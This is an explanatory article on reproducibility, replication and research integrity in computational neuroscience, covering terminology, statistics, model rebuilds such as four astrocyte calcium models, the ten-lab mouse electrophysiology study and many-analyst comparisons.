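# Reproducibility and research integrity in computational neuroscience, and how to weigh a single lab's claims

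## What do computational neuroscience labs claim, and what would it mean for a claim to hold up?

Computational neuroscience studies the brain with mathematical models and computer analysis. Some labs write equations for neurons, the cells that carry signals in the brain, and use a computer to work out what the equations imply. Others look for patterns in recordings of real brains that they or another group made. The field has thousands of models. *Challenges in Reproducibility, Replicability, and Comparability of Computational Models and Tools* (Manninen, Aćimović and colleagues, 2018) examines models ranging from chemical reactions inside a single cell to networks of neurons, including models of glia, the brain's other main family of cells.

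Most of what these labs publish makes one of four kinds of claim, or mixes them:

- A simulated model produces a phenomenon. Example: a network of 10,000 model neurons with random connections falls into a steady rhythm once its inhibitory cells are strong enough.
- An analysis finds a pattern in recordings. Example: neurons that fire in a certain order while a rat runs along a track fire in that order again while it sleeps.
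- A decoder, meaning a program that learns to translate brain activity into something else, reads information out of the brain. Example: from activity in a patient's motor cortex, a program can tell which letter the patient is trying to write.
- A trained network resembles the brain. Example: the activity inside an artificial neural network that has learned to name objects in photographs predicts how neurons in a monkey's visual cortex respond to the same photographs.

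### Four ways to hold up

Suppose a lab records from the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation, while five rats make a total of 500 runs to a fork in a maze, turning left as often as right. The lab then fits a decoder, a program that predicts each turn from the last second of brain activity before the fork. The lab uses 400 of the runs as training data, adjusting the decoder's internal numbers until its predictions fit the turns the rats took. The remaining 100 runs are the test data. The decoder cannot have memorised them because they were not used in training, so its score on them shows whether it learned anything that applies to new runs. It predicts the correct turn on 60 of the 100. The lab concludes that the hippocampus plans the coming turn, and adds a small simulated network to show how it might do so.

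This result is reproducible if someone else runs the lab's code on the lab's recordings and gets 60 again. For many computations, one can expect identical digits, according to the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a study that the US Congress ordered.

In a reimplementation, someone writes a new decoder from the published description, without the lab's code, and runs it. A score of 59 would suggest that the description was complete enough and that the original score did not come from a programming error. A score of 51 would be harder to interpret, because either program may contain a mistake, or the article may have left out a detail that matters, such as how the lab smoothed its signals.

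A result is robust if the same recordings still support it under other reasonable analyses, such as using two seconds of activity instead of one, using a different type of decoder, or excluding the slow rat. To test a simulation's robustness, researchers can slightly change a parameter or the length of the time step and check whether the rhythm persists.

The result is replicable if a different lab records new rats at a fork and can again predict their turns. In *Replicability or reproducibility?*, Miłkowski, Hensel and Hohol (2018) distinguish direct replications, which try to recreate the original study, from conceptual ones, which deliberately change an important part of it. A second lab using the same kind of maze would be doing a direct replication, while replacing the maze with a virtual-reality corridor would make the replication conceptual. A pure simulation has no data to collect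 again, so an outsider can only reimplement it or compare its predictions with new recordings.

### The same words with opposite meanings

The literature uses these terms inconsistently, and some of it swaps them. Plesser (2018), in *Reproducibility vs. Replicability*, traced the confusion to the geophysicist Jon Claerbout, who in the early 1990s was among the first to worry about whether anyone could repeat a computation. For Claerbout, "reproducing" meant running the same software on the same data, and "replicating" meant writing new software from the published description. Analytical chemists already used "reproducibility" for something much closer to Claerbout's "replicating", namely agreement between results obtained by different staff in different laboratories with different glassware.

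The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists, adopted the experimenters' definitions in 2016. Its board swapped the two definitions in 2020 to match the wider scientific community (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*). Articles from 2018 that follow the ACM, including those by Miłkowski and colleagues, therefore use "replicable" where the ACM now uses "reproducible". Manninen and colleagues also use the words in the older sense.

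| What the checker does | Usage from here on | Claerbout | ACM, 2016–2020 | ACM, since 2020 | National Academies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the authors' code on the authors' data | reproduces | reproduces | replicates | reproduces | reproduces |
| Writes new code from the description | reimplements | replicates | reproduces | replicates | no separate word |
| Collects new data on the same question | replicates | no separate word | reproduces | replicates | replicates |

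*Reproducibility and Rigour in Computational Neuroscience*, an editorial by Crook, Davison and colleagues (2020), noted that some authors in one collection of articles in the field gave the two words opposite meanings, although all of them defined their terms. It makes sense to check how a source defines its terms before believing a percentage it reports. From here on, the words have the meanings in the table's second column, even where a source uses them differently.

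### Is sixty out of a hundred a finding?

A decoder that guessed at random would still get about 50 right, and sometimes 60. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect. A fair coin comes up heads 60 or more times in 100 tosses about 3 percent of the time, so p is about 0.03 here, assuming the runs are independent, like coin tosses. By convention, many fields call a result "statistically significant" when p is below 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that the claim is false, which also depends on how plausible the claim was beforehand.

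Effect size is how big the effect is, here ten percentage points above guessing. It differs from how surprising the result is, since a tiny effect can have a tiny p-value if the study is large enough. Two common general-purpose measures of effect size are the correlation r, which runs from 0 for no linear relation to 1 for a perfect one (or to −1 if one quantity falls as the other rises), and Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the data.

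Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. If the decoder's true accuracy is exactly 60 percent, it will pass the 0.05 threshold about 62 percent of the time with 100 test runs. With 25 test runs, it will pass only about 15 percent of the time, and it must get at least 18 right, or 72 percent, to do so. A small study will therefore usually miss this effect, and will overestimate its size when it does detect it.

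The significance threshold is also a poor test of whether a replication succeeded. If a second lab scores 57 out of 100, its p-value is about 0.10, so the replication fails by the usual rule, even though 57 hardly differs from the first lab's 60. The National Academies called it "restrictive and unreliable" to accept a replication only when both studies reach significance, and advised comparing the size and uncertainty of the two results.

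### Error, questionable practice and misconduct

The hypothetical score of 60 could be wrong for reasons that are morally very different. A script might have swapped left and right for one rat unnoticed, which would be an honest error. The lab might have tried twelve time windows and reported only the one that gave 60, which would be a questionable research practice. Or someone in the lab might have altered the recorded turns until the decoder looked good, which would be misconduct.

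Official bodies define only misconduct with much precision. The rule that the US Office of Research Integrity (2025) applies to federally funded biomedical research defines it as fabrication (making up data or results), falsification (manipulating the research, or changing or omitting data, so that the record misrepresents the research) or plagiarism. For a finding of misconduct, the person must also have departed significantly from what the research community accepts, and done so intentionally, knowingly or recklessly (with indifference to a known risk). The evidence must show that the charge is more likely true than not. The rule expressly excludes honest error and differences of opinion.

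Questionable research practices are harder to define. In *Bestiary of Questionable Research Practices in Psychology*, Nagy, Hergert and colleagues (2025) defined them by consensus as ways of handling or interpreting data that are likely to mislead, typically in the researcher's interest. They excluded fraud and random error, and catalogued 40 practices. Two of the best known are p-hacking, which means testing variations until one is significant and reporting only that one, and HARKing, or hypothesising after the results are known. Earlier authors defined questionable practices differently. A well-known 2012 survey of psychologists included falsifying data among them, while the methodologist Daniel Lakens treats them as breaches of the Dutch code of conduct, and so as a form of misconduct.

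The disagreement matters because the official definition of falsification includes omitting results. A lab that hides eleven of its twelve time windows has omitted results, and the record is arguably misleading. Most such cases presumably aren't recorded as misconduct because they don't meet the other conditions: many colleagues do the same, and nobody can show that the lab knew better. The National Academies point out that an honest mistake and deliberate misconduct can be the same act with a different intent. Outsiders can rarely see intent, so a reader can often find out that a number is wrong long before anyone can say why.

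### The replication crisis, and why models were left out of it

Doubts about published research became hard to ignore in 2005, when the epidemiologist John Ioannidis argued in a widely read article that most published findings were false. In the early 2010s, psychologists showed how much freedom researchers had to steer an analysis towards statistical significance. The episode people usually mean by "the replication crisis" came in 2015, when a large group, the Open Science Collaboration, repeated 100 psychology studies and successfully replicated between 36 and 47 percent of them, depending on the criterion. The effects were on average half their original size.

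The largest recent check is SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, and its results vary widely with what "holding up" is taken to mean. Its three main studies, published in April 2026, sampled social and behavioural research from 2009 to 2018. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, tested whether the same data and analysis gave the same numbers. They found that 53.6 percent of 143 papers were precisely reproducible and 73.5 percent were at least approximately so. For *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five analysts reanalysed the data behind each of 100 studies. They reached the original conclusion 74 percent of the time, but came within 0.05 of the original effect size, in units of Cohen's d, only 34 percent of the time. *Investigating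 the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) used data independent of the original studies. It found that 49.3 percent of 164 papers replicated when judged by statistical significance, and that the median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Some of that fall is to be expected, because the team chose only positive results to repeat. Across thirteen criteria for success, the replication rate ranged from 28.6 to 74.8 percent.

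None of this covered simulations. The replication study accepted only claims from "non-simulated human data", which was reasonable for its purpose and typical of the whole movement. Miłkowski and colleagues, who also doubt that sharing all code would solve the problem, think psychologists equated replication with repeating experiments and saw science as mainly about empirical questions. Modellers had their own reasons for not checking simulations. According to Plesser, people apparently trusted the output as long as the method suited the problem, because computers are exact machines, and paid little attention to programming errors or differences between computer systems. Checking also brought little reward, because successfully rebuilding someone else's model seems to produce no new science, and a failed attempt can be very hard to diagnose.

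Another reason may be that many of the statistical tools reformers gained from the crisis do not fit simulations. A modeller can make the p-value for almost any difference as small as desired by running a program with random inputs more times, but the extra runs don't test whether the equations are right.

### A ladder of claims

One experiment or simulation can support statements of very different strength. It helps to sort them into four rungs:

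1. The code gives this output.
2. The effect exists.
3. The mechanism is right.
4. It holds in general.

For the rats, the most basic claim is that the decoder scores 60 when run on these files. Reproducing the result tests only that claim. The National Academies point out that if the lab's script has an undetected error, running it again may give the same wrong answer.

"The effect exists" means that activity in the hippocampus carries information about the coming turn. Reimplementation and robustness checks can expose a programming slip or a lucky choice of time window. Replication with new animals is a stronger test, because every reanalysis uses the same 500 runs and could be misleading if those runs were unusual. For a pure simulation, "the effect exists" means that the rhythm follows from the equations in the article and not from a bug or a rounding error. Reimplementation is then the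 main test, and the claim so far is about the model, not about any brain.

The lab's actual conclusion is about mechanism, that the hippocampus plans the turn. Suppose the rats begin leaning to one side a second before the fork, and the hippocampus merely registers their posture. The decoder would still work, and the result could be reproducible, robust and replicable in every laboratory that tried it, but the explanation would be wrong. Only an experiment that separates the two explanations would help, such as one that holds the rats' posture fixed. The lab's simulated network does not settle the matter, because it shows one way a brain could produce such a signal, and quite different networks might produce it too. Even within a single model, when the parameters are fitted with too few constraints, the conclusions can depend on which of several workable settings the modeller happened to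 find. Crook and colleagues highlight this problem from work in their collection.

The broadest claims are that a result also holds in other mazes, other strains of rat, mice, and perhaps people. The National Academies call this generalizability, the extent to which results apply in other contexts or populations. Direct replications provide little evidence of it because they keep the conditions as close to the original as possible. Conceptual replications provide more, but when one fails, it can be unclear whether the original effect never existed or occurs only under the original conditions.

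## Do published models and analyses hold up in other hands?

Modellers rarely rebuild one another's work, so nobody knows what share of published brain models others could reproduce. The evidence comes from detailed accounts of a few attempts, which are useful mainly for showing what goes wrong.

### Rebuilding four models of one kind of cell

Astrocytes, a type of glial cell, don't fire as neurons do, but the calcium level inside them rises and falls, sometimes spontaneously and sometimes in response to glutamate, a chemical that neurons release. Manninen, Havela and Linne (2017), in *Reproducibility and Comparability of Computational Models for Astrocyte Calcium Excitability*, tried to rebuild four models of these calcium changes from what the original authors had published. They picked the four from a catalogue of more than 60 and kept to simple models that treat a single cell as a point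 in space, so rebuilding them should have been fairly easy.

Each model is a set of differential equations, which give the rate at which each quantity changes. To run one, a modeller needs the equations, the parameter values (constants such as the speed of a pump in the cell), any stimulus, and the initial conditions (the starting value of each quantity). All four groups had published their equations and parameters, but only Lavrentovich and Hemkin had published initial conditions, and only their code was online. For the other three models, Manninen and colleagues read starting values off the published graphs where they could and chose the rest themselves.

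| Model | What was missing or wrong | How the rebuilt model behaved |
|---|---|---|
| Lavrentovich and Hemkin (2008) | Nothing, after a published correction | Matched all five published time courses well |
| De Pittà and colleagues (2009) | Initial conditions | Matched one of two simulations |
| Riera and colleagues (2011) | Initial conditions, a sign in one equation, probably part of the input | Came close after changes |
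| Dupont and colleagues (2011) | Initial conditions, probably a term in the calcium equation | Matched one of two figures after changes |

Riera and colleagues' article had a wrong sign in the equation for h, the fraction of certain calcium channels that are active. Active channels switch off at a rate β and inactive ones recover at a rate α, so the equation should be dh/dt = α(1 − h) − βh, but the article had a plus sign before the last term. With the plus sign, h would still grow at rate β when every channel is active (h = 1), and soon more than 100 percent of the channels would be active. The published curves look nothing like that, so the mistake was presumably in the typing and not in the simulation.

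Even with the sign corrected, the level of IP3, a molecule that makes the cell release stored calcium, still fell to 99 percent below its published minimum. Manninen and colleagues guessed that the original group had left some IP3 production switched on before the stimulus began. With that change, the minimum came within 1 percent of the published one.

The calcium equation of Dupont and colleagues was harder to reproduce. As printed, it gave only tiny oscillations. Manninen and colleagues borrowed a term from an earlier article by the same group, which makes the flow of calcium depend on how much is left in the cell's internal store. This restored the oscillations in one figure, but in the other the simulated cell oscillated too often. They concluded that their repaired equation still wasn't quite the one used to produce the original figures.

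All four models eventually ran, but Manninen and colleagues found that the published information was enough to recover the results of only one. Miłkowski and colleagues later overstated this result, summarising it as showing that three of the four models were impossible to reimplement. Four simple models are far too few to give a failure rate for the field.

The models also give conflicting results about astrocytes, a bigger problem that perfect rebuilds would not have fixed. When Manninen and colleagues raised the glutamate level from 0.1 to 2.5 micromolar, calcium rose in the model by De Pittà and colleagues, as it does in experiments, but fell in the repaired version of the model by Dupont and colleagues. The repair may explain some of that difference, but the two models of spontaneous activity are also inconsistent with each other. Lavrentovich and Hemkin's model stopped oscillating,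 or oscillated only once in ten minutes, when given any of the matching parameter values from the model by Riera and colleagues.

### Three months for one model

*A long journey into reproducible computational neuroscience* (Topalidou, Leblois and colleagues, 2015) describes an attempt to reproduce a more complicated model, published in 2013. It models how the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, select actions. The original authors supplied 6,000 lines of code in Delphi, a version of the programming language Pascal, but it would not compile because it needed software packages that nobody could find any more. The article was not enough to rebuild the model either, because it contained factual errors, omitted some details and left others ambiguous.

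In the end, two of the original authors joined the project and explained what they had done, and the group rewrote the whole model in Python, which took about three months. They say that anyone can now run the new version and get exactly the results in the original article. This is not an independent check, because the people who filled the gaps in the description had also built the original model, and any mistaken assumption of theirs could have carried over into the new code. Such a rewrite would probably take much less work now that AI agents can write and run code, though they can't determine what an ambiguous sentence was supposed to mean.

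Some of the same complaints are still being made. *CANNs* (He, Tuerhong and colleagues, 2026) concerns continuous attractor networks, which are among the standard models of how the brain keeps track of location. In these networks, a bump of activity moves across a ring or sheet of model neurons, and its position represents something like the direction an animal is facing. He and colleagues say that most published results rest on code specific to one lab, and that a student who wants to recreate a figure typically has to rebuild the model from scratch, often without seeing the original program. They give no count, and they have some incentive to describe the problem as serious because they are introducing a toolkit meant to solve it. They present their own rebuilds of recent results as reference versions, not as independent confirmation, because the corresponding author of each original study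 also co-wrote the toolkit article.

### How often is the code available?

In 2018, Miłkowski and colleagues reported that only 32 percent of 242 articles published in three prominent journals since the start of 2016 came with code, either in a supplement or in an open repository. That figure is now mainly of historical interest. Newer counts cover broader fields and suggest that a journal's rules make a large difference to whether code is shared.

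*PLOS Computational Biology* began to require code with research articles submitted after 30 March 2021. *Advancing code sharing in the computational biology community* reports that 53 percent of the journal's articles shared code in 2019 and 61 percent in 2020, rising to 87 percent among articles submitted under the new policy. More than 99.5 percent of all the articles involved code that their authors could in principle have shared. Code sharing was less common elsewhere. *Analytical code sharing practices in biomedical research* reports that 49.9 percent of a sample of 453 articles, published in eight biomedical journals between 2016 and 2021, shared no analysis code.

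These numbers measure how many authors posted something. Software searched the *PLOS* articles for signs of shared code but did not check whether the code was complete or ran. Posted code is still more dependable than a promise to share it on request. Miłkowski and colleagues describe a study of 204 computational articles in *Science*, which at the time required authors to provide data and code on request. Only 24 of the articles linked to them directly. When the investigators requested the material for the other 180, 26 percent of the authors never replied, and others asked why the investigators wanted it or made promises that they did not keep. The investigators estimated that they could have reproduced about a quarter of the results.

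### Why a rebuilt model can behave differently

A second modeller might fail to reproduce the steady rhythm in the network of 10,000 model neurons, even if the article prints every equation correctly. Something could have gone wrong at any of several steps between the equations and the figure.

An article describing a model probably leaves out some of the numbers needed to rebuild it. It may give the strength of each connection but not the delay before a signal arrives, or it may omit the initial conditions, as three of the four astrocyte articles did. Initial conditions matter when a network has two stable states, one nearly silent and one active, because they determine which state it ends up in. They matter less in the many systems that soon settle into the same behavior wherever they start. In their 2018 survey, Manninen and colleagues pointed out that more complex models are harder to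 duplicate if the authors have mistyped or omitted even one parameter.

The second modeller must also choose a time step. A computer can't follow a differential equation continuously, so it moves forward in small jumps. Consider a neuron whose voltage V, measured from its resting level, decays with a time constant τ of 10 milliseconds:

dV/dt = −V/τ

After 10 milliseconds, the exact solution is 36.8 percent of the starting voltage. The simplest numerical method, forward Euler, treats the rate of change as constant during each step Δt, so each step multiplies V by (1 − Δt/τ). Steps of 0.1 milliseconds give 36.6 percent, and steps of 1 millisecond give 34.9 percent. With steps of 25 milliseconds, the multiplier is −1.5, so the computed voltage changes sign and grows in magnitude by half at each step, although the exact solution only decays.

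An error of two percentage points would hardly matter for one decaying voltage. In a network, neurons fire when their voltage reaches a threshold, so a small error can decide whether a neuron fires now, slightly later or not at all. That change then affects every neuron downstream. How much this matters depends on the model. Manninen and colleagues got consistent results when they ran their astrocyte models with different solvers in two programming languages, so they could rule out the numerical method as the cause of their difficulties. Attractor networks are sensitive to the numerical method, according to He and colleagues, who report that small deviations can change how the bump of activity tracks a moving stimulus.

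Randomness is another source of differences. Modellers often use random numbers to wire up a network and to add noise, and the computer generates them from a starting number called the seed. Running the same program with the same seed repeats the sequence, but changing the seed changes the network's connections. A network rebuilt with an unknown seed won't match the original spike for spike, and it doesn't need to, because the claim is about networks of this kind, not one particular wiring. But if a reported rhythm appears with only 3 seeds out of 20, and the published figure shows one of those three, most attempts to reproduce the rhythm would fail, and those failures would be valid evidence against the claim.

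Even the original program may give a different result on another machine. Miłkowski and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Crook, Davison and Plesser, list among the reasons poor record-keeping and changes in the simulator, the compiler (which translates code into machine instructions) and shared software libraries. A new compiler, for example, may change the order in which numbers are added. Computers store most decimal numbers inexactly, so this can affect the last digit of the sum; (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives a very slightly different result from 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). This makes little difference in most models, but in a chaotic network, where tiny differences grow quickly, two runs can soon produce entirely different spikes.

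Miłkowski and colleagues suspect that some published models work only because of undiscovered bugs in software that no longer exists. A correct rebuild of such a model would fail, and outsiders might well blame the person who rebuilt it. Nobody can tell from the mismatch alone which of the two programs is wrong.

### Tracing a mismatch to its cause

Researchers can sometimes check whether a published model or analysis holds up if they have both the article and the code. Kressin Palacios, Li and Armeni (2025), in *Executable Science*, did this for a study in which people listened to stories during functional MRI. This method measures changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, in many small cubes of brain called voxels. The original researchers represented each word by 985 numbers that reflect its meaning and used these to predict each voxel's activity. They tested the predictions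 on a story kept out of the training data. Their score, the correlation between predicted and measured activity averaged over all voxels, rose as they trained on more stories.

Kressin Palacios and colleagues first ran the shared code on the three participants with the best data and reproduced the result. The best model's average correlation rose from 0.03 with one training story to 0.09 with 25.

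They then wrote their own program from the article's description. It showed the same benefit from more training, and the best-predicted voxels were in the same parts of the brain, but its best average score was only 0.05.

Both programs used ridge regression, a standard method that looks for weights W that make the following sum as small as possible:

‖Y − XW‖² + α‖W‖²

X contains the word features and Y the brain activity, so the first term measures the prediction error. The second term penalises large weights, and α sets the size of the penalty. To find the cause of the gap, the team moved pieces of the original code into their own program. Copying the original procedure for choosing α made no difference. When they also copied the original regression function, their score matched the published one. Before fitting, that function discarded combinations of word features that hardly varied,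 and the article had not made clear that this step was needed.

The scores of 0.05 and 0.09 each come from a reasonable version of the method, so neither is a mistake. The claim that more training data helps and the map of brain areas both held up when the method changed, but the size of the score did not. If another lab had tested better word features with an ordinary regression program and scored 0.07, it might have concluded from the published 0.09 that its features were worse.

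### Is it better to rebuild a model or to rerun it?

Miłkowski and colleagues argue that rebuilding a model from its published description matters more than rerunning its code. Rerunning the code can confirm that it produces the published numbers, and may catch a typing error in a table, but any hidden assumptions or bugs will produce the same numbers again. Someone who works only from the text has to make every assumption again, and so may notice one that the text leaves out. Miłkowski and colleagues even warn that without such rebuilding, modelling could degenerate into something like alchemy, with each practitioner working more or less alone.

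They conclude that an article should contain all and only the information someone needs to rebuild the model and judge how it relates to the brain. They would leave out the exact computing platform. If a result depends on the platform, they argue, the code is poor or the model is too fragile to have much scientific value, except in special cases such as supercomputers. They also think that too much material can do harm. In 2010 *The Journal of Neuroscience* stopped accepting supplementary material because reviewers had been asking for more and more of it and could no longer assess what they got.

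Topalidou and colleagues quote a well-known remark from the 1990s that an article about a computational result is "advertising, not scholarship", and that the scholarship is the complete software, code and data. They argue that even a compressed folder of code is not enough, because there is almost no chance that a colleague has the same combination of operating system, libraries and versions. They would like journals to run official code repositories, and articles to become interactive documents in which readers can change a parameter and see how the simulation changes.

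The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Miłkowski and colleagues also want authors to deposit code and data in open repositories. They object only to treating this as a substitute for a complete description. The brain-imaging case supports both sides. Rerunning the code would not have revealed the gap in the description, because the code worked. But Kressin Palacios and colleagues say that once the rebuilt version had failed, finding the reason would have been nearly impossible without the original code. Rebuilding tests a claim better than rerunning the code does, but the original code is often the only way to learn why a rebuild failed.

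### The same recording in ten laboratories

Unlike simulations, recordings from living brains contain variation that sharing code and data cannot remove. The best measurement of that variation comes from the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience labs. For *Reproducibility of in vivo electrophysiological measurements in mice* (International Brain Laboratory, Banga and colleagues), ten labs carried out the same experiment as exactly as they could. The authors call their subject reproducibility, but the study tests direct replication because every lab recorded from new animals.

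Each mouse looked at a screen and turned a small Lego wheel to report whether a striped patch was on the left or the right. Meanwhile, a Neuropixels probe, a thin electrode with 384 recording channels, recorded the activity of many neurons. All the labs aimed the probe at the same coordinates, to pass through part of the visual cortex, two parts of the hippocampus and two regions of the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain. They used the same surgery, training, equipment and software, and ran the experiment 121 times. The test was whether an analyst could tell which lab the data came from.

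The probes often missed their planned positions. Experimenters shifted them by about 0.1 millimetres on average, usually to avoid blood vessels, and after insertion the entry point was on average 0.36 millimetres from the planned one. That is a large error in a mouse brain, and some probes never reached the thalamic regions they were meant for. No lab was clearly worse than the others. Anne Churchland, one of the study's senior authors, named differences in brain size as a main reason in *Reproducibility is a team sport*, an essay for the neuroscience news site The Transmitter. But the study found no correlation between the size of the error and either body weight or brain volume, and its authors suspect instead that skull landmarks are an unreliable guide to the brain underneath.

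The team then excluded about a third of the recordings. They lost 18 sessions to hardware failures or missing brain images. They dropped 16 more that failed quality criteria, mostly because too many channels were noisy, and another 5 in which the mouse had completed fewer than 400 trials. That left 82 sessions with 5,312 usable neurons.

In these sessions, the basic properties of the recordings agreed well between labs. For each brain region, the team compared the number of neurons found, their firing rates, their spike size, the strength of slower electrical waves and the noise level. Only spike size in the visual cortex differed significantly between labs. A machine-learning program could tell from these measurements which region a recording came from, but not which lab.

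Neurons' responses to the task were less consistent. Papers in this field often report the proportion of neurons in a region that respond to some event, such as the appearance of the striped patch. This proportion differed significantly between labs only in the visual cortex at the onset of the stimulus, where all four mice from one lab had unusually many responsive neurons. The strength of the responses also differed between labs for some events in the thalamus. In one thalamic region, one lab saw no average change in firing around the time of a movement, while another saw a large and consistent one. The team found no explanation in the behaviour of the mice, the movements of the wheel or the position of the neurons.

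Results based on many neurons or many variables held up better. When the team summarised each neuron by its responses to the range of events and behaviours in the task, they could no longer identify which lab it came from at above-chance accuracy. They also decoded the mouse's choice, the stimulus side, the reward and the wheel speed from groups of neurons, and accuracy did not differ significantly between labs.

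A lack of significant differences can simply reflect low statistical power, so the team took two precautions. They calculated how far one lab's results would have had to shift for the test to detect it, and judged the test sensitive enough for most measures. They also did not apply the full correction that researchers normally make when they run many tests. That correction reduces false positives, but it also makes real differences between labs harder to detect, so it would have made the labs look more consistent than they were.

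Across all labs, more neurons responded to the start of a movement than distinguished left from right. In one thalamic region, 697 of 1,337 neurons did the first and 292 did the second. The difference was much less clear in the data from any one lab, so a lab working alone could have missed it even if it had done everything correctly.

*Reproducibility of in vivo electrophysiological measurements in mice* treats its results as an upper limit on the consistency to expect from the literature, because labs that work separately will differ in many more ways. Peer reviewers of the first version noted that a single lab had sliced and imaged every brain to establish where the probes had gone, so nobody knows how much more variation would have appeared if each lab had done this itself. One reviewer also asked whether a really important finding shouldn't be clear enough to show up with different equipment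 and analyses.

The benefit of the quality control is also hard to measure. Many of the rejected sessions were obvious outliers, so removing them must have made the labs look more alike. But the authors say that they could not assess whether other criteria would have led to better or worse agreement, and one reviewer asked whether they had chosen their measures of reproducibility before the study. Results are much more credible from a lab that sets its criteria in advance and reports every exclusion than from one that discards recordings until the results look right, but a reader can't tell which a lab did from the final number of sessions alone.

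### The same data in the hands of many teams

Ten labs using one analysis pipeline can show how much recordings vary. To see how much the analysis matters, researchers instead give many teams the same data.

In March 2026, about 40 neuroscientists in eighteen teams spent two days at a hackathon in Lisbon analysing the same recordings from three unnamed brain areas in 18 mice. The organisers describe the results in The Transmitter's *Eighteen teams analyzed the same neurophysiology dataset—and got wildly different answers*. One question was which area, if any, had the most sharp-wave ripples per minute. Ripples are brief bursts of fast waves, best known from the hippocampus, where many researchers think they play a part in memory.

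A common way to find ripples is to filter the recording so that only fast waves remain, track their strength over time, and count a ripple whenever the strength stays above a threshold for long enough. The analyst has to choose the frequency range, the threshold and the minimum duration. Researchers often set the threshold relative to the recording's own average, so some moments will tend to cross it even in an area that produces no ripples. Some teams at the hackathon used a method of this kind, some followed a recent consensus article, and others used deep learning detectors. The teams also disagreed about what a ripple is. Some required a slower "sharp wave" at the same moment, and some relied partly on their experience of what ripples look like.

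Of the 17 teams whose answers the organisers report, 12 said that there was no difference between the areas. But those teams' counts ranged from almost no ripples to as many as 10 per minute in each area, so they had reached the same answer from what were, in effect, different sets of events.

On two other questions, they did not even give the same answers. One was about which pair of areas had the strongest directed functional connectivity, meaning how well activity in one area predicts later activity in another. The other was about how often pairs of neurons fire together more than chance would predict. The answers were spread almost evenly over the available options, as they had been at a similar event in 2025. CON²PHYS's *Pilot studies* also reports low consensus for that event. At both events, answers to a question about decoding agreed much more. The organisers think this is because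 decoding accuracy is a single, well-defined number that different methods tend to approach. The International Brain Laboratory also found decoding consistent, although it compared labs, not analysts.

These results are preliminary and come from an article by the organisers, not a full scientific paper. The organisers made the questions vague on purpose to imitate the ambiguity of everyday research. But a lab that publishes a ripple count normally has to state how it defined a ripple, and some of the disagreement would have disappeared if everyone had used the same definition. The hackathon was a pilot for CON²PHYS, a larger study with one dataset and 15 multiple-choice questions, which accepted submissions until 30 November 2026.

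*Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known study of this kind. Seventy teams received functional MRI scans of 108 people making decisions about gambles. Each team tested nine hypotheses, each predicting activity in a particular brain region, and reported whether it had found a significant effect for each one. No two teams analysed the data in the same way.

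The teams largely agreed on four of the hypotheses. About 84 percent of teams found an effect for one of these, and about 6 percent did for each of the other three. For the remaining five hypotheses, between 21 and 37 percent of teams found an effect. Two teams picked at random would have contradicted each other 34 to 47 percent of the time, depending on which of those five hypotheses they were testing.

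Yet the teams' results were more alike than their conclusions. Before deciding what was significant, each team mapped the strength of the evidence for activity across the brain. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues found that these maps were often highly correlated even when the teams reached opposite verdicts, and an analysis that pooled the maps found a consensus. Reducing the results to a yes or no exaggerated small differences here, as it would for the rat decoders that scored 60 and 57. In the ripple question, it hid large differences behind a shared answer. In both cases, a reader would have learned more from the underlying numbers than from the verdicts.

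Competent teams can reach different results, because two teams that define a ripple differently can both count correctly. But the analyses may not all have been equally good. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, which reuses the maps of 55 of the 70 teams, explicitly treats all the analyses as correct. That assumption is convenient for studying variation, but no one has shown that it's true. Kummerfeld and Jones (2023), in *One data set, many analysts*, attribute part of the disagreement in such studies to pitfalls that analysts could avoid.

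Agreement among the seventy teams doesn't prove a finding correct, since they all analyzed the same scans of the same 108 people, and most analysts can share a flawed practice.

The spread in results shows an uncertainty that a single team's article leaves out. If one team reports 8 ripples per minute, give or take 1, and another reports 0.2, give or take 0.1, each margin of error may be correct for that team's method, but neither accounts for how the result would change with a different method. For the three brain-imaging hypotheses that almost all teams rejected, four of the seventy teams still found a significant effect. Someone who had read only one of those four analyses could not have known how unusual it was.

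Nobody at the hackathon had a reason to prefer one answer to another. The organisers stress this because a lab with a hypothesis to defend and an article to publish can choose from the same range of acceptable methods and usually knows which result it wants.

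## How can ordinary statistics produce brain findings that are not there?

A lab can publish a false finding without preferring one result to another. Ellis (2022) points out in *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* that when there is no effect, a significance test gives false positives 5 percent of the time only if its assumptions hold. Two of these assumptions are that the analyst would have run the same test whatever the data looked like and that the observations are independent. Neuroscientists can easily break both, because one recording offers hundreds of neurons to choose from, and measurements from the same animal or the same minute resemble each other.

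### Ten chances at a false positive

Suppose the rats' hippocampus carries no information about the coming turn, and the lab tests its decoder with ten different time windows. If the ten tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

In practice the alternatives overlap. Windows of 1 second and 1.2 seconds contain mostly the same spikes, so analyses using them tend to give similar results. If every pair of the ten test statistics had a correlation of 0.8, the chance of a false positive would be about 17 percent, much less than 40 percent but still more than three times the nominal rate. An outsider can rarely work out the figure for a published study, because it depends on which alternatives the lab considered and how similar they were.

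A lab can produce a false finding without running all ten tests or intending anything improper. An analyst might notice that one rat's recordings look noisy, exclude that rat and run a single test, but might have kept the rat if its data had supported the hypothesis. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this the garden of forking paths. Ellis notes that Charles Babbage described deliberate versions as early as 1830, calling selective analysis "cooking" and the selective removal of outliers "trimming".

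One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.005 for ten windows. The decoder would need to get 64 of 100 turns right instead of 59. If its true accuracy is 60 percent, its chance of passing falls from 62 percent to about 24 percent, so the lab would usually miss a real effect. The correction is also stricter than necessary when the tests overlap.

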